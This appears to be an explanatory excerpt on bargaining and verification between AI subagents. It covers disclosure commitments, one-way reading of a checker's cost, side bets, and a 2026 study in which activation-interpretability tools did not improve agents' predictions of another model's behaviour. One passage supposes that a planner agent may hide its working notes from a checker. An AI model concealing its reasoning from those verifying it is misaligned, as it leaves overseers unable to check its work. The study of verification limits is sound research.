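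Conditions on disclosure matter when proving one thing also reveals information the other side could exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors verify its military strength, but the inspection would also reveal where it is vulnerable, so it needs its rival to commit not to exploit that information. A planner may have a similar reason to hide its working notes if they reveal other things the checker could exploit. The paper describes such commitments and disclosure as beyond current systems, and presents the result as an ideal.

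In the running example, one-way reading is enough for efficient trade. If the planner can verify the checker's cost, the price can equal that cost and the planner can decide whether to buy. The budget then balances in every outcome, and the planner receives all the gains. At $q = 0.5$, other efficient prices could give the checker up to 0.75 of the 1.75 in expected gains, but the planner must keep at least 1 because its value is still private.

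Access to a subagent's internal state may not be enough to read it reliably. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter another model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use one of three tools for interpreting the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. None of the tools improved predictions for either of the two models in the main test, whichever of three model families the predictor came from. The tools often identified relevant concepts but rarely showed how those concepts affected the behaviour. Reading the difficulty of a current task might be easier than predicting the effect of a change, so these results don't rule out verification between subagents.

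Partial access changes which correlation the designer has to measure. If the planner can verify that the checker's task is hard but not how much the slot is worth to the checker, and the checker knows this, the difficulty becomes part of the shared context. Side bets can then use only the correlation that remains between the planner's value and the part of the checker's cost that the planner can't read.
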